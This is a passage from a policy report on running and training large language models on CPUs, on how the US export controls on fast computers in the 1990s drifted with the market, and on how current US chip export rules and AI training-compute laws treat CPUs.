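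GPU owners also have to choose between speed for each user and total output. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, raising the speed for each user from 30 to 100 tokens per second cut total output per GPU from 1,388 tokens per second to 249. These totals appear to include the tokens in users' prompts, so they are not comparable with the CPU speeds above. Newer GPUs and software have greatly raised the totals. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports about 11,200 tokens per second per GPU for a 2026 DeepSeek model at 50 per user, apparently also counting prompt tokens. In April, the same hardware had produced about 2,200.

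Batching works on CPUs too. Yang and colleagues found that an expert took almost the same time to process 16 tokens as one, because most of that time was spent fetching the expert's weights. In their test of Mixtral, a smaller model with eight experts per layer, a CPU stayed competitive with a workstation GPU at small and moderate batch sizes but fell behind at larger ones.

A user who can wait could exploit this by running many requests at once. With 1,024 requests, generating one token for each would take the two Xeons about half a second to read the model and 0.7 seconds to do the arithmetic at 20 per cent of peak speed. They could then write around 1,400 tokens per second in total, though each request would get little more than one. This estimate leaves out the memory needed to store each request's accumulated text and the time needed to read it. Even so, it suggests that CPUs are at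 much less of a disadvantage in bulk work with no deadline than in live conversation.

### One user, a firm and 10,000 agents

For one person, 7 tokens per second is enough for most purposes. It comes to about 600,000 tokens a day, nearly the length of *The Lord of the Rings*. If Carrigan's machine ran constantly for three years, the hardware would cost about $9 per million tokens, before electricity. DeepSeek's reported costs are about $0.52 per million tokens written, including the cost of reading prompts, so an individual who only wanted cheap text would use DeepSeek's service. A private machine makes sense for someone who wants to keep their data at home, or who does not want a company to see or refuse their requests. That person could also rent a CPU server from Amazon instead of buying the hardware, and Arm publishes instructions for running R1 on one.

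A firm can use a CPU server for work that can run overnight. At the speeds reported for Kimi-K2.5, reading a 1,000-token document and writing a 1,000-token answer takes about two minutes, so one server could process about 300 documents in ten hours. The test's write-up recommends CPU servers for this kind of work but not for interactive chat.

For a chatbot that many employees use at once, a smaller model is more practical. AMD, which sells both CPUs and GPUs, considers CPUs alone sufficient for models of up to about 20 billion parameters when users can wait seconds to minutes. If the model is not a mixture of experts, every request uses all of its weights, so processing even a few requests together improves efficiency. Lenovo Press's *Power-Efficient LLM Inference with Intel Xeon 6 Processors* tested 1 to 128 simultaneous users and found that each user got slower answers as the number of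 users increased.

The gap is widest for large numbers of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through many successive actions. Suppose an organisation wants to run 10,000 copies of R1, each generating 10 tokens per second. At DeepSeek's average of 1,850 tokens per second per GPU, 54 H800s could generate the text. The organisation would need about 1,400 Xeon servers if each handled seven agents, or 6,800 at the speed Intel measured for one request at a time. The servers' processors alone would cost $50 million to $240 million, compared with $1.6 million for the GPUs.

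### Long reasoning and long prompts

R1 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in writing before it answers. At 7 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes 43 seconds, but if the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits about 48 minutes for the reply to begin. At 50 tokens per second, that wait would be less than 7 minutes. Agents multiply the delay because they may reason before every action.

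Later tokens also take longer to produce, because the computer has to reread stored data about all the earlier tokens for each new one. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, on rented H100s, allowing 256,000 tokens of text instead of 16,000 makes each new token 3.6 to 7 times as expensive, depending on the model.

Reading a long prompt can be an even bigger obstacle. It involves large matrix multiplications, so arithmetic speed matters again and a matrix unit helps. The two Xeons, which have a matrix unit in every core, took 1.9 seconds to read 1,024 tokens with Intel's software and about 25 seconds with llama.cpp. AMD's chip has no matrix unit. In *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference*, a further test on the AMD machine, Kimi-K2.5 took 44 minutes to read a 16,000-token prompt and then wrote only 2.4 tokens per second. The earlier write-up reports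 9.3 tokens per second with a limit of 128,000 tokens, but does not specify how much text the model had read.

Adding one GPU makes the server much faster. When the testers moved the attention layers to a GPU and left the expert layers in ordinary memory, the server generated about 19 tokens per second and processed prompts of around 5,000 tokens at 88 to 129 tokens per second. A limit on large clusters of AI chips would hardly affect someone who needed only one GPU.

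Users can also keep the text short. Belcak and colleagues had models regularly replace their history with a summary, and found little or no loss of accuracy across a wide range of long tasks. They describe short contexts as roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, which the AMD machine would still process slowly. But if agents can work well with less stored text, CPU servers become more useful for long tasks.

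### The work CPUs do for agents

AI companies are buying more CPUs in 2026, mostly for work other than running the models. For example, an agent that repairs software writes a command such as "run the tests". A CPU runs the command inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks Belcak and colleagues used, has 500 software repair tasks from real projects. The agent succeeds at a task if its changes pass tests it has not seen.

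Developers can train models in similar environments through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful actions more likely. GPUs generate the model's text and update its weights, while CPUs run the software being repaired, the simulated websites and the scoring programs. The CPUs' share of the work branches constantly and involves little matrix arithmetic, so it suits them for the same reasons poker did.

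This work has contributed to the shortage of server CPUs. DIGITIMES expects shipments to pass 48 million in 2027, about 70 per cent more than in 2025. Nvidia now sells its own CPU, Vera, for agent workloads. The cloud company DeepInfra reports in a press release that agents account for nearly 30 per cent of the almost five trillion tokens it processes each week (StorageNewsletter, *Benchmark Study from DeepInfra Confirms Nvidia Vera CPU Outperforms Leading CPUs*, 2026). It found Vera up to 2.2 times as fast as competing CPUs, though Nvidia had given it early access to the chip.

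CPUs also prepare data and schedule work for the GPUs in the same server. Signal65's *Improving AI Inference with AMD EPYC Host CPUs* (2026) found that the speed of GPU servers varied notably with the CPU they used.

In both roles, CPUs complement GPUs, and more GPUs usually mean more work for the CPUs. A rise in CPU orders is therefore weak evidence that anyone is replacing AI chips with CPUs. But the rise makes an unusual order harder to notice, and a company that bought CPUs to run environments could use them to run models instead.

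### What limits on AI chips can still control

Limits on AI chips can slow the training of new models and make it expensive to run many copies. They have much less effect on an individual who already has the weights and a server with enough memory. A government could still restrict large services built on a released model, but it would have to monitor ordinary servers to prevent private use. It would have to impose any controls on training or release before the weights became public.

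The harm one slow copy of a model could do depends on the task. Mass fraud or a large automated cyberattack may need thousands of copies working quickly, so a shortage of AI chips would be an obstacle. But advice on making a weapon might take only a few thousand tokens, and waiting an hour for it would hardly matter.

A government with a machine like LineShine could also run models on a large scale without GPUs, though it would still need suitable software and a way to divide the model among many small memories. LineShine matches about five times as many H100s in memory bandwidth as it does in 16-bit arithmetic, so a limit based only on arithmetic speed would understate how well such a machine could generate text.

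## US export controls on general-purpose computers

The United States has already tried to control ordinary computers. In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell any computer above a certain speed to countries such as China, Russia and India. Ordinary machines kept reaching the limit, and the government raised it nearly a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002.

### MTOPS and the four tiers

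The government set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance. Manufacturers calculated a computer's score from its hardware alone, using a formula that combined the speed of each arithmetic unit, the length of the numbers it handled and, to a lesser extent, how fast data moved inside the machine. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, treats one MTOPS as roughly a million floating-point operations per second. By that conversion, a single Xeon 8380 would score about 3 million MTOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, about 15 times the 2002 limit.

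The controls were meant to keep potential adversaries from using fast computers for nuclear weapons design, codebreaking and submarine detection. From 1996, the performance limit depended on the buyer's country. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes four tiers of countries.

| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | No licence needed |
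| 2 | South America, South Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Sales essentially prohibited |

Most of the argument was about tier 3. The next table shows the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries. The first two rows predate the tiers.

| Date | Limit, MTOPS |
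|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The separate limit for military buyers rose from 2,000 to 6,500 in the 1999 revision, and the government abolished it in August 2000. Some changes took effect months after their announcement. From 1996 to 2002, the civilian limit doubled about every 15 months. CPUs doubled in speed roughly every 18 months in those years, and the number of CPUs per server also grew.

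### Limits that followed the market

By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a single-chip desktop computer could exceed 2,000 MTOPS, the military limit until early that year. The best-known example is Apple's Power Mac G4 of 1999, which Apple advertised as powerful enough to fall under the export controls.

Officials responded by setting the limit just above the performance of the computers manufacturers expected to sell. According to the General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (2000), they arrived at 28,000 MTOPS by adding a small margin to 26,000, the score of the eight-processor servers that the industry expected to be widely available in early 2001. The 2002 limit apparently had a similar origin. One of Intel's new Itanium chips scored 6,500, and a popular type of server with 32 of them scored 190,000.

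GAO objected that this method did not consider what the computers could do for a foreign military. An earlier study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change released. The President's report to Congress on the new limit mentioned only 22 applications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found the increase to 85,000 inadequately justified, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the case for 190,000 again focused on the availability of such computers.

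The law required an assessment of the military risks, and the administration never did a proper one, but even a careful assessment could not have made a mass-market chip controllable.

### A test of controllability

Goodman and colleagues had tried to put the choice of limit on a firmer basis. They argued that export controls on computers make sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require fast computers.
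2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems.
3. Sellers and governments can effectively control the computers.

If the premises hold, the limit can be set anywhere between the fastest computer that nobody can control and the slowest computer good enough for the applications worth protecting. For mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of weapons research applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasts and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. *Building on the Basics* became much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995.

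To find the lower bound, they considered six properties of a computer.

| Property | A computer is harder to control if |
|---|---|
| Size | it is easy to move and needs no special room |
| Age | it is old enough for a second-hand market to exist |
| Scalability | the buyer can add processors without the manufacturer's help |
| Number in use | there are more than the manufacturer can track, which companies put at anything from 200 to several thousand |
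| Distribution | dealers and other companies resell it |
| Price of the smallest version | it costs less than about half a million dollars, which a university department could pay |

Silicon Graphics' Challenge series failed on most of these counts. The company had sold several thousand of the machines, many through other firms. It was confident that it still knew where nearly all of them were, but it might not know how powerful each one was, because a customer could buy a small version below the limit and plug in more processors later.

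Goodman and colleagues assumed that a machine of this kind became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale, so they could forecast the lower bound from products already on the market. They expected the bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade. The government raised the limit to 20,000 in February 2000, so the forecast was good.

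The upper end of the range moved much less. An application's minimum needs stay the same or fall as algorithms improve, while the speed of uncontrollable computers keeps rising. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000. Controls could therefore delay a particular application by some years but not prevent it permanently.

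### Joining small machines into a large one

A buyer could also connect many computers below the limit into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues considered most clusters uncontrollable because these were built from ordinary workstations, standard network equipment and free software. They still left clusters out of their lower bound, because a cluster was useful for fewer jobs than a tightly integrated machine with the same MTOPS. The connections between a cluster's workstations were 10 to 100 times slower than those inside the integrated machine.

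Clusters did well when each computer could work alone for a long time, as in analysing a large set of images, but did badly at weather prediction, where each computer repeatedly needs results from the others. For many applications, clusters of up to about 16 workstations could match a more integrated system.

Five years later, GAO thought that clusters had made the whole system of controls ineffective. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later confirmed this, and estimated that connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. One of GAO's two photographs of such clusters came from a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

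The figure of 70,000 probably overstated what clusters could do. GAO warned against multiplying the score of one machine by the number of machines, because this ignores the time needed to distribute work and exchange results. Livermore found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without the manufacturer's software people had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. But even a third of the performance of a very fast machine was useful to a country that could not buy one, and China and India had plenty of skilled labour to run clusters.

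GAO collected 12 alternatives to the existing system without endorsing any. Some of them resemble current proposals for AI chips:

- **Counting processors** would be simpler than calculating MTOPS, but experts had no agreed definition of a processor, and some processors were much more capable than others.
- **Controlling network equipment** would address clusters directly. However, manufacturers around the world already made such equipment, and only some high-end products looked controllable.
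- **Remote monitoring** would require the buyer's cooperation, and officials said it could not reveal what a computer was being used for.

### From MTOPS to adjusted peak performance

In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending export controls on fast computers because no meaningful standard for such controls existed, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. The House rejected a repeal of that law in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. The Bush administration had already lifted controls on most exports of general-purpose microprocessors in January 2003. Sellers still needed a licence to export them to military users in countries such as China and Russia, so controls on single chips now depended more on who the buyer was than on how fast the chip was.

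Adjusted peak performance replaced MTOPS as the measure for complete computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control agreement between supplier countries, approved the new measure in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in 2006. It is a weighted count, in trillions, of the additions and multiplications a computer can perform per second on numbers of 64 bits or more.

Adjusted peak performance suits scientific simulation but is a poor measure of how useful a chip is for AI. Before any weighting, LineShine's LX2 processor would score almost as high as an H100, though it is far slower at training. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic would score zero, even if it could train a language model quickly.

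### What the controls delayed

Goodman and colleagues consider the controls very effective during the Cold War, with few known cases of a hostile country secretly obtaining and using a Western supercomputer. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the most powerful computer the Soviet Union put into series production, reached 94 million operations per second with ten processors, while the American Cray-1 of the 1970s had a peak of 160 million with one. China started work on a Cray-1 equivalent in 1978 and had a working machine in 1983. That machine's successor, at 400 million operations per second, took until 1992.

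The controls were only part of the reason for this lag. Both countries also had weak chip industries, and the controls prevented them from compensating by buying abroad.

The controls caused delay in India but also encouraged competition. The Indian Weather Bureau received a Cray in 1986, under conditions that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers were frustrated by these restrictions and by the high price of foreign machines, so they built their own from commercially available chips. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which had 64 processors and a peak of 1.5 billion operations per second, nearly eight times the US limit that year. They later installed Param computers in India, Canada, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom.

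Enforcement became harder after 1996, when exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) describes how several fast computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China in 1997 without a licence. After the United States found out, China's military research institute in Changsha returned a Sun computer in November 1997, and Russia agreed after two years of negotiations to move 16 IBM computers out of a nuclear weapons centre. By January 2002, US officials were behind on about 700 inspections of exported computers.

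In 2000, export controls still made sense for specialised supercomputers. These machines handled problems that can't be split among the computers in a cluster, and others, such as those in battlefield operations, that need an answer faster than a cluster can provide it. Industry experts thought manufacturers sold only about 300 of these machines each year. By the standards of Goodman and colleagues, 300 machines from a few companies are easy to track.

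### The refusal to license Intel processors in 2015

In August 2014, the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply processors for some of the Chinese company Inspur's supercomputer projects. Intel confirmed to The Register in April 2015 that it had applied and that the department had refused. The processors included ordinary Xeon server CPUs and the Xeon Phi, a chip with many small cores for parallel arithmetic.

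The refusal held up an upgrade of Tianhe-2, which was then first on the TOP500 list. According to Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades*, the machine had 80,000 Intel processors and ran at more than 33 petaflop/s (0.033 exaflop/s), and China wanted to raise this above 110 petaflop/s that year. In February 2015 the department also put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on its Entity List, so sales to them required a licence. China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects* quotes the official reason, that Tianhe-2 and its predecessor "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

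The refusal is often said to have prompted China to design its own processors, and there is some evidence for this. The upgrade depended on new Intel chips, so the builders had to find a replacement. China's leading machines since then, including the new Sunway and LineShine, use Chinese processors. India had also responded to export restrictions by building its own computers.

The timing is strong evidence against the claim in its simple form. Sunway TaihuLight, a predecessor of the new Sunway machine, took first place on the TOP500 with Chinese processors in June 2016, about a year and a half after the refusal. Developing a processor and building a machine of that size normally takes several years, so the work must have started before the refusal. China had been building supercomputers since 1978. According to Lu Yutong, who later became LineShine's chief designer, it already planned to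 have a 100-petaflop/s machine by the end of 2015 (reported in insideHPC's *Feds Restrict Intel Processors in China*, 2015).

The refusal probably gave Chinese supercomputing centres a reason to rely on China's processor programme, although it did not start that programme. Controlling sales by buyer also proved to have limits. When the department listed five more Chinese organisations in 2019, it had to add four aliases used by one of the institutions listed in 2015, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*. It listed seven more organisations in 2021.

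### How AI chips differ

A single AI chip would do badly on the 1995 test of controllability. It is small and costs about $30,000, other companies resell it inside their servers, and its owner can connect it to thousands more. Manufacturers also sell millions of AI chips each year. In 2000, computer companies forecast that they would make tens of thousands a month of the chips and systems that officials considered uncontrollable.

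The number of makers does not fully explain why AI chips are easier to control than computers were in 1995. At that time, American companies and firms licensed to make American designs produced almost all the processors used in workstations and parallel computers. The computers still could not be controlled, because so many companies built and resold them. The supply of AI chips is concentrated at more stages, including manufacturing, lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, so governments have more places to intervene.

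A more important difference is the number of chips a buyer needs. In the 1990s a single computer could help design a weapon, so one unlicensed sale mattered. A training run on the scale of GPT-4 takes thousands of H100s. A smuggler who obtained a few hundred would still have far too few, so controls on AI chips can slow down a frontier project even if many chips get past them.

Training also depends on fast links between chips, much as weather prediction did in the 1990s, so collecting old computers would not be enough. Running many copies of a trained model is more like the image analysis that early clusters did well, because the copies can work independently.

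If Intel and AMD put their planned matrix instructions into CPUs for everything from laptops to servers, mass-market computers will be able to do fast matrix arithmetic. A regulator with a fixed limit on the speed of each chip might then face the same problem as in the 1990s, and have to either raise the limit every few years or require licences for ordinary computers.

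## How current AI rules treat CPUs

US export controls on AI chips apply to any processor, including a CPU, that exceeds certain performance limits. Most server CPUs are far below those limits, but Intel's largest Xeon is close to the main one and may exceed it. AI laws in the EU, California and New York instead depend on how many operations are used to train a model, so a developer cannot avoid them by using CPUs.

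### What the export entry covers

The main US control on AI chips is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains to tell exporters when they may need a licence. The version of 3A090 in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units", which include all CPUs, when they reach certain scores.

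Note 3 to ECCN 3A090 lists types of chip that the entry covers, such as GPUs, tensor processing units and co-processors. CPUs are not on the list, but the note uses the word "include", so other types could be covered too. A CPU maker could still argue that CPUs are excluded, because the next note mentions chips "excluded from ECCN 3A090 under Note 2 or 3". That argument looks weak, since Note 3 contains no exclusion and the entry's limits refer only to performance.

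Purpose matters only for chips that score below 4,800, which are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This exempts most laptop processors and graphics cards, but not server CPUs.

The entry uses two scores:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is 2 × the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, × the bit length of the numbers. Datasheets normally count each step as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts.
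- **Performance density** is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Dies are the separate pieces of silicon in a chip, and the calculation includes only those with modern, non-planar transistors.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
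| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density test stops a company from avoiding the rules by dividing a fast chip into several slower ones. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of only 3,958, but its density would still be 19.4 and paragraph a would still cover it. CPUs have lower densities because their caches and control logic take up area without adding to TPP.

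The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced these two paragraphs in October 2023. It also added matching paragraphs to nine other entries, for products that reach the 3A090 scores but belong elsewhere on the list. For example, server CPUs contain encryption circuits, and encryption products have their own entries.

### How CPUs score

The next table shows TPP scores calculated for processors from earlier sections. The H100 score also appears in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

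| Processor | Peak, trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| LX2 (LineShine), 8-bit | 960 | 8 | 7,680 |
| LX2 (LineShine), 16-bit | 240 | 16 | 3,840 |
| Xeon 6980P at 3.2 billion cycles per second | 419 | 16 | 6,700 |
| Xeon 6980P at 2.0 billion cycles per second | 262 | 16 | 4,200 |
| SW26010-Pro (Sunway) | 55.3 | 16 | 880 |
| A64FX (Fugaku) | 13.5 | 16 | 220 |
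| Xeon 8380, no matrix unit | 5.9 | 32 | 190 |

**Number format.** The LX2 scores above 4,800 only in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic it scores about 3,850. A designer could bring such a chip below 4,800 by slowing its 8-bit arithmetic, without affecting training in BF16. Paragraph b would still cover the chip unless its dies totalled more than 2,400 square millimetres.

Whether the Xeon 6980P scores above 4,800 depends on the clock speed used in the calculation. It passes 4,800 at about 2.3 billion cycles per second, which is between its base speed and the 3.2 billion it can reach on all cores. BIS requires the highest speed theoretically possible, and assumes this is the highest the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, which favours a score above 4,800. Intel could argue that the chip cannot sustain 3.2 billion cycles per second during heavy matrix arithmetic.

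Even at the base speed, the 6980P is within the TPP range of paragraph b. It would fall outside the paragraph only if its dies had a total area of more than about 2,600 square millimetres, over three times the largest area a lithography machine normally prints in one exposure. The dies are probably smaller than that, so by this arithmetic the chip needs a licence for China at either speed, although Intel may calculate its score differently.

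CPUs without matrix units are much further from the limits. A 192-core chip with the Xeon 8380's vector units and clock speed would score about 900. AMD's current server CPUs have no matrix unit, so the entry probably covers none of them.

ACE, the set of matrix instructions that Intel and AMD plan to share, could change this. If every core had enough multipliers to execute one ACE instruction per cycle, the same 192-core chip would score about 7,200. If the designer reused the vector unit's multipliers instead, the score would stay near 900. The export limit gives a company that wants to sell in China a reason to choose the slower design.

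Personal computers are further below the limit. A desktop CPU running at 5 billion cycles per second would need 59 cores with full-speed ACE to reach a score of 4,800, and the data-centre exemption applies below that score. The government will therefore not soon face the problem it had in the 1990s, when ordinary desktop computers exceeded its limits.

### Which sales need a licence

The list of countries for which exporters need a licence changed in November 2026. The Biden administration had introduced a worldwide requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the replacement returns to a list of countries that includes China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that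 buyers will pass chips on to China. Buyers in those five countries are exempt if their headquarters or ultimate parent company is American and the exporter files monthly reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses licences for China, but since January 2026 it has individually considered applications for some chips that American companies export directly from the United States. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 billion bytes per second. BIS chose these limits to admit Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The 6980P is well below both limits, with a TPP of at most about 6,700 and a bandwidth of 845 billion bytes per second.

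The exporter also has to meet several conditions. It may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders, which could be difficult for Intel because some American customers already wait up to six months for a Xeon.

(The government has started to use TPP for other purposes too. U.S. Customs and Border Protection applies a tariff from January 2026 to certain imported chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500. The H100 is in this band, while the CPUs in the table are all well below it.)

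### Renting CPUs in another country

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips have rented them in data centres abroad, often in South-East Asia. The November 2026 rule restricts this by requiring a seller to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS counts linked data centres together. If a data centre's operator won't disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation.

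The *Toaster* article calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit. At the utilisation assumed earlier, they would take a little over two years to train a model of GPT-4's size, so the rule restricts companies well before they have enough GPUs to train such a model quickly.

A CPU's TPP counts towards the 12 million limit only if the chip falls under 3A090 or one of the matching entries. The 44,000 Xeon 6980Ps that could do the same training run in 100 days total about 185 million TPP, 15 times the limit. If Intel sold a slightly slower version that fell outside the entry, none of its TPP would count. The two million Xeon 8380s needed for the run total more than 370 million TPP, and none of that counts either.

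It is also uncertain whether BIS has the power to regulate rented computing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority, but Congress has not passed the bill. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

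### Processors designed and made in China

LineShine's LX2 has a TPP well above 4,800, so an American company would need a licence to sell China an equivalent processor. But China designed the LX2 itself and, if Morgan is right about the manufacturer, also made it. The limit on exports of finished chips could not have prevented this. The more important controls cover foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and the equipment and memory that chip makers need.

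The foundry rules cover far more CPUs than the performance limits do. They apply to advanced logic chips, which include any logic chip made with 16-nanometre or newer technology. A foundry outside China that wants to ship one must presume that paragraph a covers it. Until November 2026, there were two main ways to overcome this presumption:

1. An approved or authorised designer could declare the chip's TPP and performance density. To be authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries and must not have a Chinese parent company.
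2. The foundry or an approved packaging company could declare that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chips without high-bandwidth memory would get a higher limit of 35 billion in 2027.

Under the November rule, designers that are in China or have a Chinese parent company generally can no longer use the second way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They now have to be approved or authorised. A Taiwanese foundry that makes a server CPU for a Chinese company therefore generally needs a licence, even if the CPU is as slow as the Xeon 8380. The January 2026 exception covers only exports from the United States, so BIS still presumes that it will deny licences for shipments to China from other countries.

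The restriction also affects Israeli designers of advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that they cannot become authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

China can still use its own factories, and the United States tries to limit what they can produce. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that added eight entries to the control list and revised eight more. These entries cover chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory, and related software and technology.

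Paragraph c of 3A090 now also covers high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 billion bytes per second per square millimetre of its area. The control applies to separate stacks and generally exempts memory already packaged with a processor. LineShine needed about 363,000 stacks, so the memory for a similar machine would have to come from a Chinese supplier, old stock or smuggling.

Controls on chip factories restrict both CPUs and AI chips, but they may restrict AI on CPUs more. If the 6980P's dies total 2,000 square millimetres, its performance density at base speed is 2.1, a ninth of the H100's. A country would then need about nine times as much advanced silicon to get the same TPP from such CPUs. A government with limited factory capacity would therefore get more AI computing by making AI chips, though it might still make CPUs if it also wanted them for simulation or other work.

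The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made chips because their makers used American technology. If a foreign-made 3A090 chip is subject to US rules, it stays subject to them after a company builds it into a server. This authority could deter foreign buyers if China tried to export machines like LineShine, but it gives American officials no practical way to stop their use in Shenzhen.

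### Laws that count training operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same number.

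None of these thresholds depends on the type of chip. TPP counts a 32-bit operation as twice a 16-bit one, but these laws count each as one operation. Utilisation doesn't matter either, because a processor performs no operations while it waits for data. The smaller run from the earlier section, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed only the EU threshold, and the larger, at 5 × 10²⁶, would exceed all three. The EU threshold is about 300 times the number of operations used to train Fugaku-LLM.

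The next table shows the hardware needed to reach each threshold in 100 days, assuming the same utilisation as before. The last row gives the time LineShine would need at its measured training speed.

| | EU, 10²⁵ operations | California and New York, 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Xeon 6980Ps | 22,000 | 221,000 |
| Xeon 8380s | 980,000 | 9.8 million |
| LineShine | 75 days | about 2 years |

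But a training run would be easier to hide on CPUs. These laws rely on developers to count and report their own operations. A government that suspects a developer of not reporting can look for large purchases of AI chips, but 22,000 Xeons would be hard to notice among the server CPUs sold in a year. The processors would draw about 11 megawatts, which is normal for a data centre. A very fast network would be a better clue, though other kinds of computing need one too.

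Some evidence does not depend on the hardware. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and engineers would know about a training run whatever chips it used. Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it and judge whether the developer could have trained it with as little computation as claimed.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report US computing clusters that had fast connections between machines and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The rule applied to any type of chip, but the threshold was too high to cover some clusters that could train a model of GPT-4's size in 100 days. Examples include a cluster of 44,000 Xeon 6980P CPUs, which would peak at about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and a cluster of 5,900 H100 GPUs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

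More efficient training would weaken all these laws. If the computation needed to match GPT-4 fell by two-thirds each year, after three years it would be less than a thirteenth of the EU threshold. The progress that made CPU training affordable would also put a model as capable as GPT-4 outside the laws.

### Location checks and other functions built into chips

Some policymakers want AI chips to have features that help enforce the export rules. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed location-verification software that its customers could choose to install.

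One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

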